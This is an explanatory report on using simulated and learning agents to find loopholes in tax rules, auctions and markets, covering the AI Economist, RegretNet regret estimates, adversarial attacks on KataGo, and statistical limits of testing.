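# Testing institutional rules with simulated agents: tax, shared resources, markets and law

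## What it means to stress-test a rule in simulation

A simulated stress test looks for weaknesses in a rule before it takes effect. Researchers write the rule into a computer model, add simulated agents that pursue their own gain, and watch whether the agents find a profitable way around the rule's purpose. A Chilean tax once had this kind of weakness. It was much higher on cars than on panel trucks, the windowless vans that tradesmen use. Sellers soon offered a panel truck with glass windows in place of the panels and upholstered seats in the back, so buyers could get something close to a car while paying the truck tax. Joel Slemrod retells this case in *Buenas Notches* (2013), a paper on the sharp lines that tax codes draw, along with one from Indonesia, where a tax preference for motorcycles led to a three-wheeled "motorcycle" with benches for up to eight passengers.

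In this report, a rule is any stated condition that fixes what people may do or what they gain or lose by doing it, such as a tax bracket, a fishing quota or a filing deadline. An exploit is a strategy that gains by defeating the purpose of a rule. If the strategy stays within the letter of the rule, as in the case of the Chilean trucks, the gap it uses is a loophole. Tax research has mostly studied such behaviour after it happens. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025), a paper on automated searches of tax law, points to only a handful of studies that look for loopholes in advance.

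### The parts of a test

Every simulated stress test of a rule needs an encoding of the rule, a set of possible moves, payoffs, agents that choose among the moves, and a measure of whether the rule served its purpose. *Using deep Q-learning to understand the tax evasion behavior of risk-averse firms* (Goumagias, Hristu-Varsakelis and Assael, 2018) shows all five clearly in a model of one firm in a simplified Greek tax system.

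The encoding is the rule written as numbers and code. The firm owes 24% of its income in tax. It faces a 5% audit rate, and an audit can go back five years. A firm caught hiding income pays the missing tax plus a penalty of 24% for each year of delay, and the penalty is cut by 40% if the firm pays promptly. The government occasionally offers an amnesty called closure, in which the firm pays 2.3% of a year's income for each year still open to audit, and auditors can no longer examine those returns.

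The action space is the set of moves that a simulation allows its agents. Each year this firm decides what share of its income to hide, in steps of one percentage point, and whether to buy closure if the government offers it. That makes 202 combinations. The firm cannot move abroad or split into two firms.

A test can find only responses that the simulated agents are able to make. Slemrod's *Buenas Notches* describes an Israeli property tax that illustrates this limit. In one zone of Jerusalem in 2010, the yearly rate was 40.68 shekels per square metre for flats of up to 120 square metres and 54.70 for larger ones, so the yearly tax jumped by about 1,682 shekels just above 120 square metres. A simulated buyer who can choose only a floor area may well choose 120 square metres. Slemrod reports hearing that people also buy two adjacent flats below the limit and knock down the wall between them.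 A simulated buyer can do this only if the programmer has made it possible to buy two flats and join them.

Payoffs set what each outcome is worth to the agent. The Greek firm has yearly income *R*, faces a tax rate *r* and hides a share *u* of its income. In a year with no audit and no closure it keeps *R*(1 − *r* + *ru*), which is 76% of its income if it hides nothing and all of it if it hides everything. With closure it also pays the fee, and after an audit it pays back taxes and penalties. The firm values keeping an amount *z* at *z*^(1−λ)/(1−λ), where λ is its risk aversion. A higher λ gives bad years more weight relative to good ones.

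The agent here is a program that learned by trial and error to collect as much of this value as it could over time. When closure (the tax amnesty) was on offer every year, the agent hid all its income, bought closure every time, and never faced an audit. In the model, such a firm keeps 97.7% of its income, and the state collects 2.3% instead of the 24% it is owed by law. This is an exploit but hardly a loophole, because hiding income is illegal even though buying closure is legal.

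The fifth part, the measure, was the tax the state could expect to collect, or equivalently the amount of evasion. A poorly chosen measure can completely hide a rule's failure. In 1989 Mexico City banned most drivers from using their vehicles on one weekday per week, according to the last digit of the licence plate. A household with two cars whose plates are banned on different days can obey the rule and still drive every day, so a simulation that scored the ban by counting violations could have given it a perfect score. Davis (2008), in *The Effect of Driving Restrictions on Air Quality in Mexico City*, found no evidence in pollution monitor readings that the air had improved, and other data pointed to a rise in the number of vehicles.

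### Three kinds of agent

The chooser is the part that has changed most over the years. *VISA* (2026), a standard format for describing simulations, treats it as a replaceable component. The description lists what the agent observes, what its decision changes, and the method that connects them. The method can be a hand-written formula, a trained program or a language model, and the rest of the description keeps its form.

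The first simulated agents were hand-written, meaning that the researcher decides in advance how each type of person behaves. Most agent-based models, which simulate many separate decision-makers whose interactions produce the overall result, use agents of this kind. Economists adopted these models to study tax evasion because, as *Income Tax Evasion Dynamics* (2011) explains, they can handle large populations of different people who influence each other directly.

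*Controlling tax evasion fluctuations* (Westerhoff, Lima and Zaklan, 2008) gives a particularly simple example. It places 400 agents on a 20-by-20 grid, each with four neighbours. At any moment an agent is either an honest taxpayer (*S* = +1) or an evader (*S* = −1). The model is borrowed from physics, where it describes how atoms in a magnet tend to line up with their neighbours. In each period an agent switches sides with probability 1/(1 + e^(2*Sm*/*T*)), where *m* is the sum of the neighbours' values and a higher *T* makes neighbours less influential. At the value of *T* used for the grid, an honest agent switches with a probability of about 97% if all four neighbours evade, 50% if two do, and 3% if none do.

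Without audits, this population swings between mostly honest and mostly evading over 50,000 periods. The authors then added a fixed probability that each agent is audited in a given period, and evaders who are caught must stay honest for a set time. On the grid, an audit rate of 0.5% with a single period of forced honesty almost ended the swings. On a network in which a few agents have very many contacts, it took an audit rate of 4.5%.

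The model can therefore measure how much auditing limits a known abuse, although the answer depends heavily on which agents copy which. It cannot reveal an abuse that its designers had not thought of. Its agents have no income and face no tax rate. They cannot relabel a car or found a second company, because they can only switch between two states. They also imitate one another rather than pursue gain, so the model is a stress test in a weak sense at best.

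Later models are more detailed but have the same limit. Di Mauro, Pluchino and Biondo (2018), in *A Game of Tax Evasion*, gave their agents money. A taxpayer pays 2 units per turn, while an evader risks a 40% chance of losing 3. They also added a third type that alternates at random between paying and evading. *Stochastic compliance/evasion dynamics in tax models* (2026) still sorts people into preset compliant and evading groups, and in its worked example each audit moves 10% of the partial evaders into the compliant group. The modeller therefore chooses how a single audit affects behaviour. *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) calls the general problem a knowledge bottleneck, since modellers must anticipate and specify whatever will matter to people's decisions.

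One advantage of hand-written agents is that anyone can trace their behaviour directly to their settings. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) therefore ran them as a reference in the same simulated environment as language-model agents.

Reinforcement learning replaces written behaviour with training by trial and error, in which a program comes to favour actions that earned more reward. The Greek firm learns this way, as do the simulated workers of the AI Economist, the best-known project in the field. Goumagias and colleagues needed the method because their firm's situation depends on its last five years of decisions, which gives about 64 trillion combinations of situation and move, too many to work through one by one. They trained the firm on 50,000 simulated histories of 250 years each. In a simpler case with a known exact solution, the learned strategy came within 0.5% of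 the best achievable income.

When the amnesty was offered at random or every five years, the firm learned to buy it except just after an audit. The firm combined its moves into this strategy on its own, which is more than the agents on the grid could do, but the authors still supplied the moves.

A language-model agent is a language model that is given a role, a memory and a set of actions, then repeatedly asked what to do next. In *LLM Economist* (2025), each simulated worker receives a written biography, sees its income before tax, and adjusts how much it works. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino argue in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) that older agents could not respond to anything they weren't programmed for, whereas language-model agents can behave in ways no one specified in detail.

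This helps with finding exploits, but the benefit is easy to overestimate. Although a language model can describe a panel truck with windows, the simulation must still translate that description into an action. In *LLM Economist*, a worker that thinks of a tax shelter can't use it, because workers can only choose how much to work. In the simulated market in Chupilkin's *Artificial Institutions* (2026), the program treated any answer it could not interpret as a decision not to take part. Results from language-model agents are also harder to reproduce, because providers change their models and the same prompt can yield different answers.

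### Testing the agents or testing the rule

Studies in this field often mix tests of agents with tests of rules. A test of agents compares models under the same rule to see which trades best, cheats most or cooperates longest. A test of rules keeps the agents the same and changes the rule, which is what a lawmaker choosing between two drafts needs. If researchers change the rule and the model at the same time, they cannot tell which change produced the result.

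Chupilkin's experiment varied the trading rule while keeping the buyers' values and sellers' costs fixed. Four buyers valued a good at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85, so the largest possible gain from trade was 120 per period. In a call market, everyone submits a sealed price and the program matches them all at once. In a posted-offer market, sellers name take-it-or-leave-it prices, and in a posted-bid market, buyers do. In a continuous double auction, traders arrive one at a time and either accept a standing offer or post their own. In bilateral bargaining, the program pairs buyers and sellers at random. Chupilkin ran ten markets for each combination of trading rule and language model, using four models, and recorded the percentage of the possible gain that the traders realised.

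| Model | Call market | Posted offer | Posted bid | Continuous double auction | Bilateral bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 92.3 | 68.2 | 68.0 | 80.4 | 54.4 |
| GPT-5 | 98.2 | 74.8 | 85.8 | 89.1 | 57.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.8 | 54.8 | 51.1 | 81.4 | 33.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100.0 | 68.2 | 59.8 | 35.2 | 81.0 |

Each row compares the rules for one model, and each column compares the models under one rule. Averaged over the models, the call market realised 88.6% of the possible gain and bilateral bargaining 56.4%. But the continuous double auction is the best of the five rules for Claude Sonnet and the worst for Gemini, so a ranking based on one of these models would not hold for the other. Chupilkin concludes that researchers should study the model and the institution as a pair. The experiment measured efficiency and did not ask the traders to look for exploits, but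 a finding that a rule is hard to exploit may also hold only for the models tested.

Goumagias and colleagues ran both kinds of test with their firm. They held its risk aversion at 2.6 and varied the amnesty. The firm hid 29% of its income on average if the amnesty was never offered, 43% if it was offered every five years, and 100% if it was always available. It hid 40% if the amnesty had a one-in-five chance of being offered each year, but this isn't a finding, because they chose 2.6 to reproduce the estimated level of evasion in Greece. They also held each amnesty rule fixed and varied the risk aversion, and more cautious firms mostly hid less.

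### False alarms and misses

A stress test can raise a false alarm by finding an exploit that works only in the simulation. The exploit of the Greek amnesty could be one, depending on how a real tax office behaves. In the model, any firm can buy closure at a fixed price, whatever its returns show. The strategy would fail if the office refused to sell closure to firms that declare no income.

Odd results can also come from the way the modeller wrote the agents. In one set of runs by Di Mauro and colleagues, penalties above 6 units left evaders poorer than taxpayers, but evasion did not fall. Agents in that model change their habits when they run short of money or when their neighbours behave differently, but they never compare what honesty and evasion would pay. The failure of heavy fines to deter evasion may therefore reflect this switching rule more than how fines work. Di Mauro and colleagues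 say the effect would be worth testing in the real world.

The opposite error is a miss, where the simulation never shows a real exploit. Misses are harder to notice because a test that overlooks an exploit looks the same as a test of a sound rule. A model of the Chilean tax in which buyers can choose only between "car" and "truck" would miss the truck with windows, no matter how long it ran or how capable its agents were.

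An agent can also miss an exploit that lies within the action space. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, warns that learning programs can settle on inferior strategies without any sign that something is wrong. The agent may also be too well behaved to use an exploit. Hoshino and colleagues studied matching mechanisms, which are procedures that assign people to schools or jobs based on the preferences they report. Their language-model agents reported truthfully at substantially higher rates than human subjects in comparable experiments. One of the mechanisms compared was a variant that does not guarantee that honesty is the best policy. A simulation with agents like these can miss advantageous lies that an adversary, meaning a person, firm or AI system that actively looks for exploits, would be willing to tell.

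## What finding an exploit proves, and what finding none proves

One working exploit is enough to show that a rule fails as encoded. For example, the simulated Greek firm exploited the tax amnesty, and anyone with the program can replay its strategy to check. Showing that a rule has no exploit is much harder, because the claim covers every possible strategy and a search tries only some of them. Software engineers have the same problem with bugs. *STADS* (2018), a paper on estimating what a round of software testing has missed, quotes their standard maxim that testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent.

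An exploit found in a simulation breaks the encoded rule, but not necessarily the real one. *Antiproof* (2026), a paper on automated searches for security flaws in software, distinguishes a proof of vulnerability, which triggers a flaw in isolation inside a test program, from a proof of exploitability, which carries out a complete attack on a deployed system. A flaw triggered in the test program can still be harmless, because the test program had privileges that an attacker would lack or because another part of the system blocks the attack. An exploit of a simulated tax is a proof of vulnerability. To learn whether it threatens the real tax, someone has to trace it through the actual statute and the tax office's procedures, or try it.

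### Why the gain a search finds is a lower bound

Some exploits save a taxpayer pennies and others empty the treasury, so researchers also measure their size. Exploitability is the most an agent can gain by deviating from the behaviour that a rule intends. Write *s*₀ for the intended behaviour, such as declaring all income, and *u*(*s*) for the average payoff of a strategy *s*, given the rule and what everyone else does. Then

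exploitability = max *u*(*s*) − *u*(*s*₀), taken over every possible strategy *s*.

The strategy that reaches this maximum is the best response. A search tries only some strategies and reports the best one it finds, which can't beat the best response, so the reported gain is a lower bound on exploitability. The Greek firm kept 97.7% of its income instead of 76%, so exploitability in that model is at least 21.7% of income. The bound holds only if researchers run the strategy enough times for luck to average out, because a learning program's own forecast of how much it will earn can be too high.

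Exploitability also leaves out collusion. *ApproxED* (2023), a paper on computing stable strategies in games, defines exploitability as what players can gain by individually changing strategy. An auction could score zero on this measure and still lose money to two bidders who agree to keep prices low.

In small games, a computer can find the best response to a player by working through every position. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, say this is feasible for games up to the size of a form of two-player poker with fixed bet sizes, which has about 10^14 decision points. Without fixed bet sizes, the game has around 10^160. For games of that size, they hold the player's strategy fixed and train a second program, the attacker, to beat it by trial and error, which produces an approximate best response.

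They tested this method on games whose true exploitability is known. In two small games, neural-network attackers recovered between 86% and 97% of it. Results were more uneven in a larger poker game. Against a player that acts at random, the neural-network attacker recovered 98.9%, while an older search built on hand-written poker knowledge recovered 64.6%. Against a player that always matches the bet, the neural-network attacker recovered 69% and the older search 99.1%. Without the true figures, nobody could have told from either search's result that it fell short. Each result is a lower bound, so the larger one is always the better estimate, which is a good reason to attack a rule with several kinds of search.

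### Auctions that looked honest

Auctions designed by neural networks show how large the shortfall can be in tests of economic rules. *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (2017) introduced RegretNet, a network that takes bids as input and outputs who gets each item and what each bidder pays. It is trained to raise revenue and to reduce how much bidders can gain by lying. Auction researchers call this gain "regret". It is a bidder's payoff from the best possible false bid minus the payoff from a truthful one, with everyone else's bids held fixed. Regret is the auction's exploitability when truthful bidding is the intended behaviour.

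Nobody can compute regret exactly for a large auction. With 1,000 possible bids on each of ten items, a single bidder has 10^30 possible reports. Designers therefore start from random false reports, repeatedly adjust each one in the direction that raises the bidder's payoff, and record the largest gain they find.

*Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) re-tested several of these networks with a better search. For each item, the search tries 1,000 evenly spaced bids while the bidder stays truthful about everything else. It then starts the usual nudging from the best of these single-item lies, alone and combined. The table gives the results for three bidders and ten items, where a bidder values each item between 0 and 1. Regret is in thousandths.

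| Network | Regret, original search | Regret, new search | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.54 |
| ALGnet | 1.56 | 4.73 | 5.55 |
| RegretFormer | 5.17 | 365.80 | 6.18 |

RegretNet's figure stayed about the same, but RegretFormer's rose about 71-fold. RegretFormer also had the highest revenue, which You et al. conclude probably came from abandoning truthfulness. Anyone comparing the three networks on their original figures would have thought RegretFormer raised more money while being only slightly less truthful.

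Changing the search method revealed much more of the error than searching harder did. *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (2022), which introduced RegretFormer, also estimated regret by nudging false reports, starting from a single random point. When You and colleagues applied RegretNet's much heavier search, with 1,000 starting points and 2,000 nudges from each, the estimate only doubled, to 10.59. ALGnet's search uses fewer starting points and nudges, but each nudge is a hundred times smaller, and it produced an estimate of 144.02.

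For ALGnet, a longer search from 300 starting points did raise the estimate, from 0.14 after 100 nudges to 4.63 after 1,000, but another 1,000 nudges added only 0.04. An estimate that has levelled off like this is more trustworthy than one from a single short search. But levelling off may only mean that this kind of search can't turn up anything more, and even the figure of 365.80 is still a lower bound.

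### How much 300 clean runs are worth

Suppose that each independent run of a search has a 0.1% chance of finding an exploit. Researchers who do 300 runs would have about a 74% chance (0.999^300) of finding none, even though an adversary who makes 5,000 attempts of the same kind would have about a 99.3% chance (1 − 0.999^5000) of finding at least one.

Clean runs put an upper limit on the hit rate. If the true hit rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% and solving gives the limit, *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper on small medical trials, uses this formula for the upper limit on the risk of a harm that no patient has suffered. For more than about 30 runs, the limit is close to 3/*n*, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean runs, researchers can say with 95% confidence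 that the hit rate is below about 1%.

That is weak protection, because an adversary with 5,000 attempts is nearly sure to succeed at a hit rate of 1%, or even 0.1%. To be 95% confident that such an adversary has at most a 5% chance of succeeding, the researchers would need about 292,000 clean runs, or 58 for every attempt the adversary can make.

The bound also applies only to the searcher that made the runs. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing evidence on the harms of medical treatments, gives the rule of three together with the question of how thorough the methods used to detect harm were. A trial that never measures blood pressure will record no cases of high blood pressure, however many patients it enrols. Similarly, if simulated workers can only change their hours, a finance ministry would learn nothing from 300,000 clean runs about the exploits an accountant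 might find.

The formula also assumes that runs are independent. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that guided searches break this assumption, because each attempt builds on earlier ones. A program that plays 10,000 rounds while learning has not made 10,000 independent attempts. Training it afresh from many random starting points comes closer to producing independent attempts.

*STADS* offers another way to judge when to stop testing, based on how often a new input makes a program do something it has not done before. An input that reveals a new flaw counts as new behaviour, so the chance that the next input reveals a new flaw is at most the chance that it produces new behaviour. Testers of a tax rule could keep a similar count of new arrangements of companies and payments. If one run in fifty still produces a new arrangement, they have stopped too early. This estimate, too,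 covers only what the searcher in use can reach.

### Superhuman Go programs and dedicated attackers

A rule or a program can do very well against the opponents it faces in training and still lose badly to an attacker who studies only that rule or program. The best-known evidence comes from KataGo, the strongest public program for the board game Go when researchers attacked it. KataGo learned by playing against itself, so it faced an equal in every training game, but this training left a serious weakness that the attack exposed.

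Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network for its response to any position but could not see the network's internal settings. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength, after using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Amateur human players beat the same attacker. Its only strategy was to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capture the ring. KataGo typically estimated its own chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

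One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a KataGo program on a public server. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

Researchers found the ring attack after fixing another weakness in KataGo. An earlier attacker had won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead, by tricking it into passing too soon and losing on points. That attacker needed only 0.13% as much training as KataGo. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing early, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games, so they trained a new one against the repaired version, and it learned the ring attack. KataGo's developer then added ring positions to KataGo's training. The ring attacker's win rate fell to zero in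 one set of 50 games, but after the attacker was trained further, it won 47% of games against the same network, which was by then searching more deeply.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more systematically:

- KataGo's developer continued the training on ring positions. A new attacker beat the resulting network in 91% of games with a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. This attacker used 6% as much computing power as its target.
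- The researchers alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. The final program beat nearly every earlier attacker nearly every time, but a fresh one won 81% of games with less than 5% of the program's computing power. Its win rate fell to 4% when the program searched eight times as deeply.
- They built a Go program on a different type of neural network, in case the old design was to blame. It lost 78% of games to a variant of the ring attack.

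None of the defences stopped an attacker that could adapt, but they did make attacks take more effort. Defending against any one fixed attack was easy. Attacks may become easier, though. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method that looks for situations in which game-playing programs fail, and it doesn't require training an attacker.

These attacks exploited weaknesses in a player rather than in the rules of Go, so they carry over only partly to institutions. They apply most directly to whoever administers a rule, because an adversary can study how a tax office or an automated fraud filter usually responds. They also apply to a rule that its designers have adjusted until a particular set of simulated agents can no longer beat it. A tax schedule with two brackets has far fewer places where a weakness could go unnoticed than a large neural network. However, statutes are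 public, so an adversary can copy the rule and practise against it in private, as the attackers did with KataGo.

### What a proof adds

Formal verification replaces the search with a mathematical proof that a property holds for every possible sequence of moves in a model. *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (2020) applies this idea to RegretNet. It changes the network's design so that an exact optimisation method can calculate a guaranteed upper bound on the gain from lying, whereas the usual search gives only a lower bound. Each upper bound applies to only one set of bidders' valuations. The certified networks also had lower revenue and higher regret than the original, and the paper does not determine whether the new design or its tuning was responsible.

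A ceiling of this kind holds only inside the model. The Jerusalem property tax, for example, charges a higher rate per square metre on flats above 120 square metres. If each buyer in the model can choose only one flat, a short proof shows that anyone who occupies 130 square metres pays 7,111 shekels a year. But a family that buys two flats of 65 square metres and removes the wall between them pays 5,288. The proof is valid, but it doesn't cover this case because the model doesn't let buyers combine flats.

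The same thing has happened to real software. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) describes seL4, the core of an operating system. Its developers wrote 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code to show, among other things, that one program could not read another's secrets. Four years later, the Spectre attack broke this guarantee by inferring secrets from small differences in how long the processor took. The properties proved for seL4 did not cover timing.

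Böhme also stresses that the right property is hard to state. A verifier needs a precise condition, but an attacker can meet that condition and still defeat its purpose, as a household with two cars can under Mexico City's driving ban.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes giving AI systems safety guarantees by using a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks whether the system meets the specification within the model. It argues that testing alone is not enough where safety is critical. It also notes that a more abstract model can make verification easier but may predict less accurately. The same trade-off applies to tax rules. A proof may be possible for one firm with a few choices, but adding trusts, mergers and foreign subsidiaries soon makes the model too large for a proof, and a partial search is then the practical option.

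### Four premises for transfer

Finding no exploit in a simulation supports the conclusion that the real rule is robust only if the simulation encodes the rule faithfully, gives agents every move that real adversaries have, matches what people really gain and lose, and uses a searcher at least as capable as those adversaries. It is safer to err by giving the simulated agents more moves and larger rewards than real people have. If the rule still holds, the result is stronger, although some of the exploits found in such a model will be false alarms.

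Faithful encoding is becoming more urgent because language models can now write the simulations. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026), five language models turned descriptions of nine simple games into formal models, three times each. Of the 135 results, 134 passed a strict check that they ran and were consistent, but only 28 exactly matched the researchers' reference versions. That comparison overstates the problem somewhat, since two sound formal models can divide the same situation into different steps. Still, the main error was added structure, which matters in a stress test because an invented move can produce an exploit that doesn't exist. Omitting a move can also hide a real exploit. Two teams can guard against these errors by encoding the rule separately and examining every difference, though this would not catch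 faults in simulation software that both teams use.

No one can show that an action space is complete, because that would require a list of every idea anyone might have. Testers can check whether the model can express known tricks, such as the panel truck with windows. Passing this check is necessary, but it doesn't show that the model can express tricks nobody has tried yet.

A simulation can include every possible move and still get the payoffs wrong. Goumagias and colleagues set their simulated firm's risk aversion to match tax evasion under existing policy, but people may behave differently once the policy changes, a problem economists call the Lucas critique. A model can also leave out some rewards. A trader who loses money in an electricity market might earn more from a bet elsewhere on the price of electricity, but a simulation of the first market would show only the loss. Testers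 can rerun the search with a range of payoffs to see whether the rule still holds.

The auction and Go results cast the most doubt on the premise that the searcher is able enough to find an exploit if one exists. Testers can measure this ability by planting a known loophole in the rule and seeing whether the search finds it, much as Timbers and colleagues tested their attackers on poker players whose weaknesses they could calculate. Success shows that the searcher can find that type of loophole. But a real tax rule has to withstand the most able of thousands of advisers, not just a typical taxpayer. These advisers work for years with tools that improve after the test is over, and once one of them finds an exploit, the others can copy it. Only the record of rules after they take effect can show how often tests succeed despite this disadvantage.

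These premises are demanding, but a defender of simulated testing can reply that a search doesn't need to be complete to be useful. Böhme compares security tools to fishing nets, which are useful even though some fish slip through every net. He recommends looking for a flaw, repairing both the system and the method that missed it, and starting again.

The reply is sound when testers and adversaries tend to find the same flaws. Suppose a rule has an easy exploit, found in one run in 100, and a hard one, found in one run in 100,000. A search of 300 runs has a 95% chance of finding the easy exploit. If the drafters then close it, an adversary's chance of success in 5,000 attempts falls from near certainty to about 5%. This assumes that the adversary searches the way the testers did and that the repair opens no new gap. The first assumption failed in Go, where attackers who trained against the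 repaired program found new ways to win. The second can fail in law whenever an amendment creates a new boundary between what is taxed and what is not, so testers need to search the amended rule from the start.

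## Tax rules tested on learning agents: the AI Economist

The simulated Greek firm learned to exploit a tax system that stayed fixed while it trained. In the AI Economist, the government also learns. It is a program called the planner, which sets income tax rates and revises them as simulated workers learn how to do well under them and change their behaviour. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) described a first version, built at Salesforce Research, and a later paper with the same main title (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) described a revised one. In both versions, the workers found a way to pay less tax without being programmed to.

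### An economy of gatherers and builders

The simulated world, called Gather-Trade-Build in the 2021 version, is a grid of 25 by 25 cells for four agents or 40 by 40 for ten. Wood and stone appear at random on certain cells, and an agent collects them by moving onto those cells. An agent with one unit of each can build a house, which earns it 10 to 30 coins depending on its skill. Agents can also trade wood and stone through a market, at prices of up to 10 coins. At each step an agent picks one of 50 actions: four moves, 44 kinds of offer to buy or sell, building, or doing nothing.

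A run lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of each year, the planner sets a marginal rate for each of seven income brackets, which applies only to the income within that bracket. The bracket boundaries follow the US federal income tax, with one coin standing for $1,000. Rates run from 0 to 100% in steps of five percentage points, which allows about 1.8 billion different schedules. At the end of the year, the program collects the tax and shares it equally among the agents. Taxable income is the change in an agent's coins over the year, so agents owe nothing on stored wood and stone.

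Each agent learns to maximise its utility,

*u* = (*C*^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) − *L*,

where *C* is the number of coins it holds, *L* is all the labour it has done so far, and η is 0.23. A move costs 0.21 units of labour and building a house costs 2.1. The formula makes an extra coin worth less to a richer agent: about 1 unit of utility to an agent with one coin, and about 0.2 to an agent with 1,000.

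Suppose an agent with 1,000 coins can build a house that pays 22. Without tax, the house adds about 4.5 units of utility, well above the 2.1 units of labour it requires. At a tax rate of 80%, the agent keeps 4.4 coins and, in an economy of four, gets another 4.4 back as its quarter of the redistributed tax. Those 8.8 coins add only 1.8 units of utility, less than the labour, so the agent is better off not building. The planner has to manage this trade-off, because high rates redistribute more of each coin earned but discourage agents from earning.

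The agents learned to specialise in ways that made economic sense, without being instructed to. Those with low building skill gathered and sold materials, while those with high skill bought materials and built.

The planner maximises one of two measures of social welfare. The utilitarian measure is a weighted average of the agents' utilities, with more weight on poorer agents. The other measure is equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins, and equality is 1 − *gN*/(*N* − 1), where *N* is the number of agents and *g* is the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. Equality is 1 if everyone has the same amount and 0 if one agent has everything.

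If four agents hold 100, 100, 100 and 500 coins, equality is 0.5 and productivity is 800, so the score, which is the product of the two, is 400. Four agents with 100 coins each also score 400. By this measure, society would lose nothing if the richest agent's extra 400 coins disappeared, which many people would dispute.

### Training the workers and the planner together

Zheng and colleagues call their method two-level reinforcement learning. At the inner level, workers learn to maximise their own utility under the current taxes. At the outer level, the planner learns which taxes lead to high welfare once the workers have responded. Both levels learn from the same simulations. In the 2021 version, each round of training runs 30 copies of the economy for 200 steps, then updates the workers' neural network 40 times and the planner's four times.

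This kind of training is unstable because each side keeps changing the problem the other is trying to solve. When the planner raises a rate, some work may no longer be worth the effort. As the workers adjust, what the planner has learned about which rates work well goes out of date. Both sides also try random actions to learn, which can ruin the early stages. An untrained worker wanders about, expends effort, earns almost nothing, and may learn to do nothing. An untrained planner may set rates so high that even good work goes unrewarded.

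Zheng and colleagues steadied the 2021 version with curricula, which make the task harder in stages, and with entropy regularisation. Entropy measures how evenly a program spreads its choices. It is zero if the program always makes the same choice and highest if it makes all choices equally often. Regularisation here means adding a bonus for entropy to the training goal, so that the program keeps exploring. Training goes as follows:

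1. The workers learn in an economy without taxes. Labour costs them little at first and then rises to its full level.
2. Taxes begin with a cap of 10% on every rate. The cap rises to 100% over 27 million steps.
3. A large entropy bonus makes the planner choose rates almost at random early on, so the workers practise under a wide range of taxes. The bonus shrinks over 50 million steps.
4. As the bonus shrinks, the planner starts to favour the rates that produce more welfare. The workers and the planner go on adapting to each other until this taxed phase has lasted a billion steps.

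The random taxes are especially useful for a stress test because a worker trained under only one schedule would respond clumsily to a new one. Its failure to exploit the new schedule would then be very little evidence that the schedule is hard to exploit.

The published welfare figures are averages over the last 3,000 runs of this joint training, so the planner's taxes were tested on workers that had trained alongside it. The Go program KataGo did very well against the opponents it met in training, but lost to attackers trained solely to beat it. A stricter test of the AI Economist would freeze the finished planner and train new workers against it from scratch. The training also does not guarantee that workers find their best response. Rawat notes that small choices in how programmers implement reinforcement learning can decide whether it settles on a solution at all.

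### The Saez formula as a baseline

To judge the planner's taxes, Zheng and colleagues needed a strong rival. They chose a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001, which gives the best marginal rate at each income *z* in a simple economy:

τ(*z*) = (1 − *G*(*z*)) / (1 − *G*(*z*) + *a*(*z*)*e*(*z*)).

*G*(*z*) is the value society places on an extra coin for people who earn more than *z*, relative to an extra coin for the average person. *a*(*z*) is large when many people earn about *z* and few earn more. *e*(*z*) is the elasticity of income, the percentage by which people's income rises when the share they keep of each extra coin rises by 1%.

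The formula balances two effects. A higher rate at *z* collects more from everyone who earns above *z*, but it also discourages the people who earn about *z* from earning more. An error in the elasticity can produce a very different tax rate. If *G* is 0.25 and *a* is 2, an elasticity of 0.87 gives a rate of 30%, while an elasticity of 3 gives 11%.

The 2021 version first compared the planner with the formula in an economy that meets the formula's assumptions. A hundred workers each choose their hours once, and no worker's best choice depends on anyone else's. A worker with hourly wage *w* who keeps a share *k* of each extra coin chooses hours *l* to maximise the utility *kwl* − 0.0005*l*^3.5. This expression leaves out the tiny share of their own tax that workers get back. Income is then proportional to *k*^0.4, so the elasticity is 0.4 at every wage.

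In this economy, the planner arrived at nearly the same tax schedule as the formula, and the difference in welfare was not statistically significant. This is good evidence that two-level training can find a known optimum. The experiment could not test gaming, because workers in a one-period economy cannot move income between years.

### Gains over the Saez tax

The Saez formula's assumptions don't hold in Gather-Trade-Build, because its agents trade with each other and act over ten tax years. The table gives the AI Economist's gains over the Saez tax in the main map layout.

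| Version | Agents | Gain in utilitarian welfare | Gain in equality times productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 4 | 8% | 12% |
| 2021 | 10 | 2% | 8.6% |
| 2020 | 4 | – | 16% |

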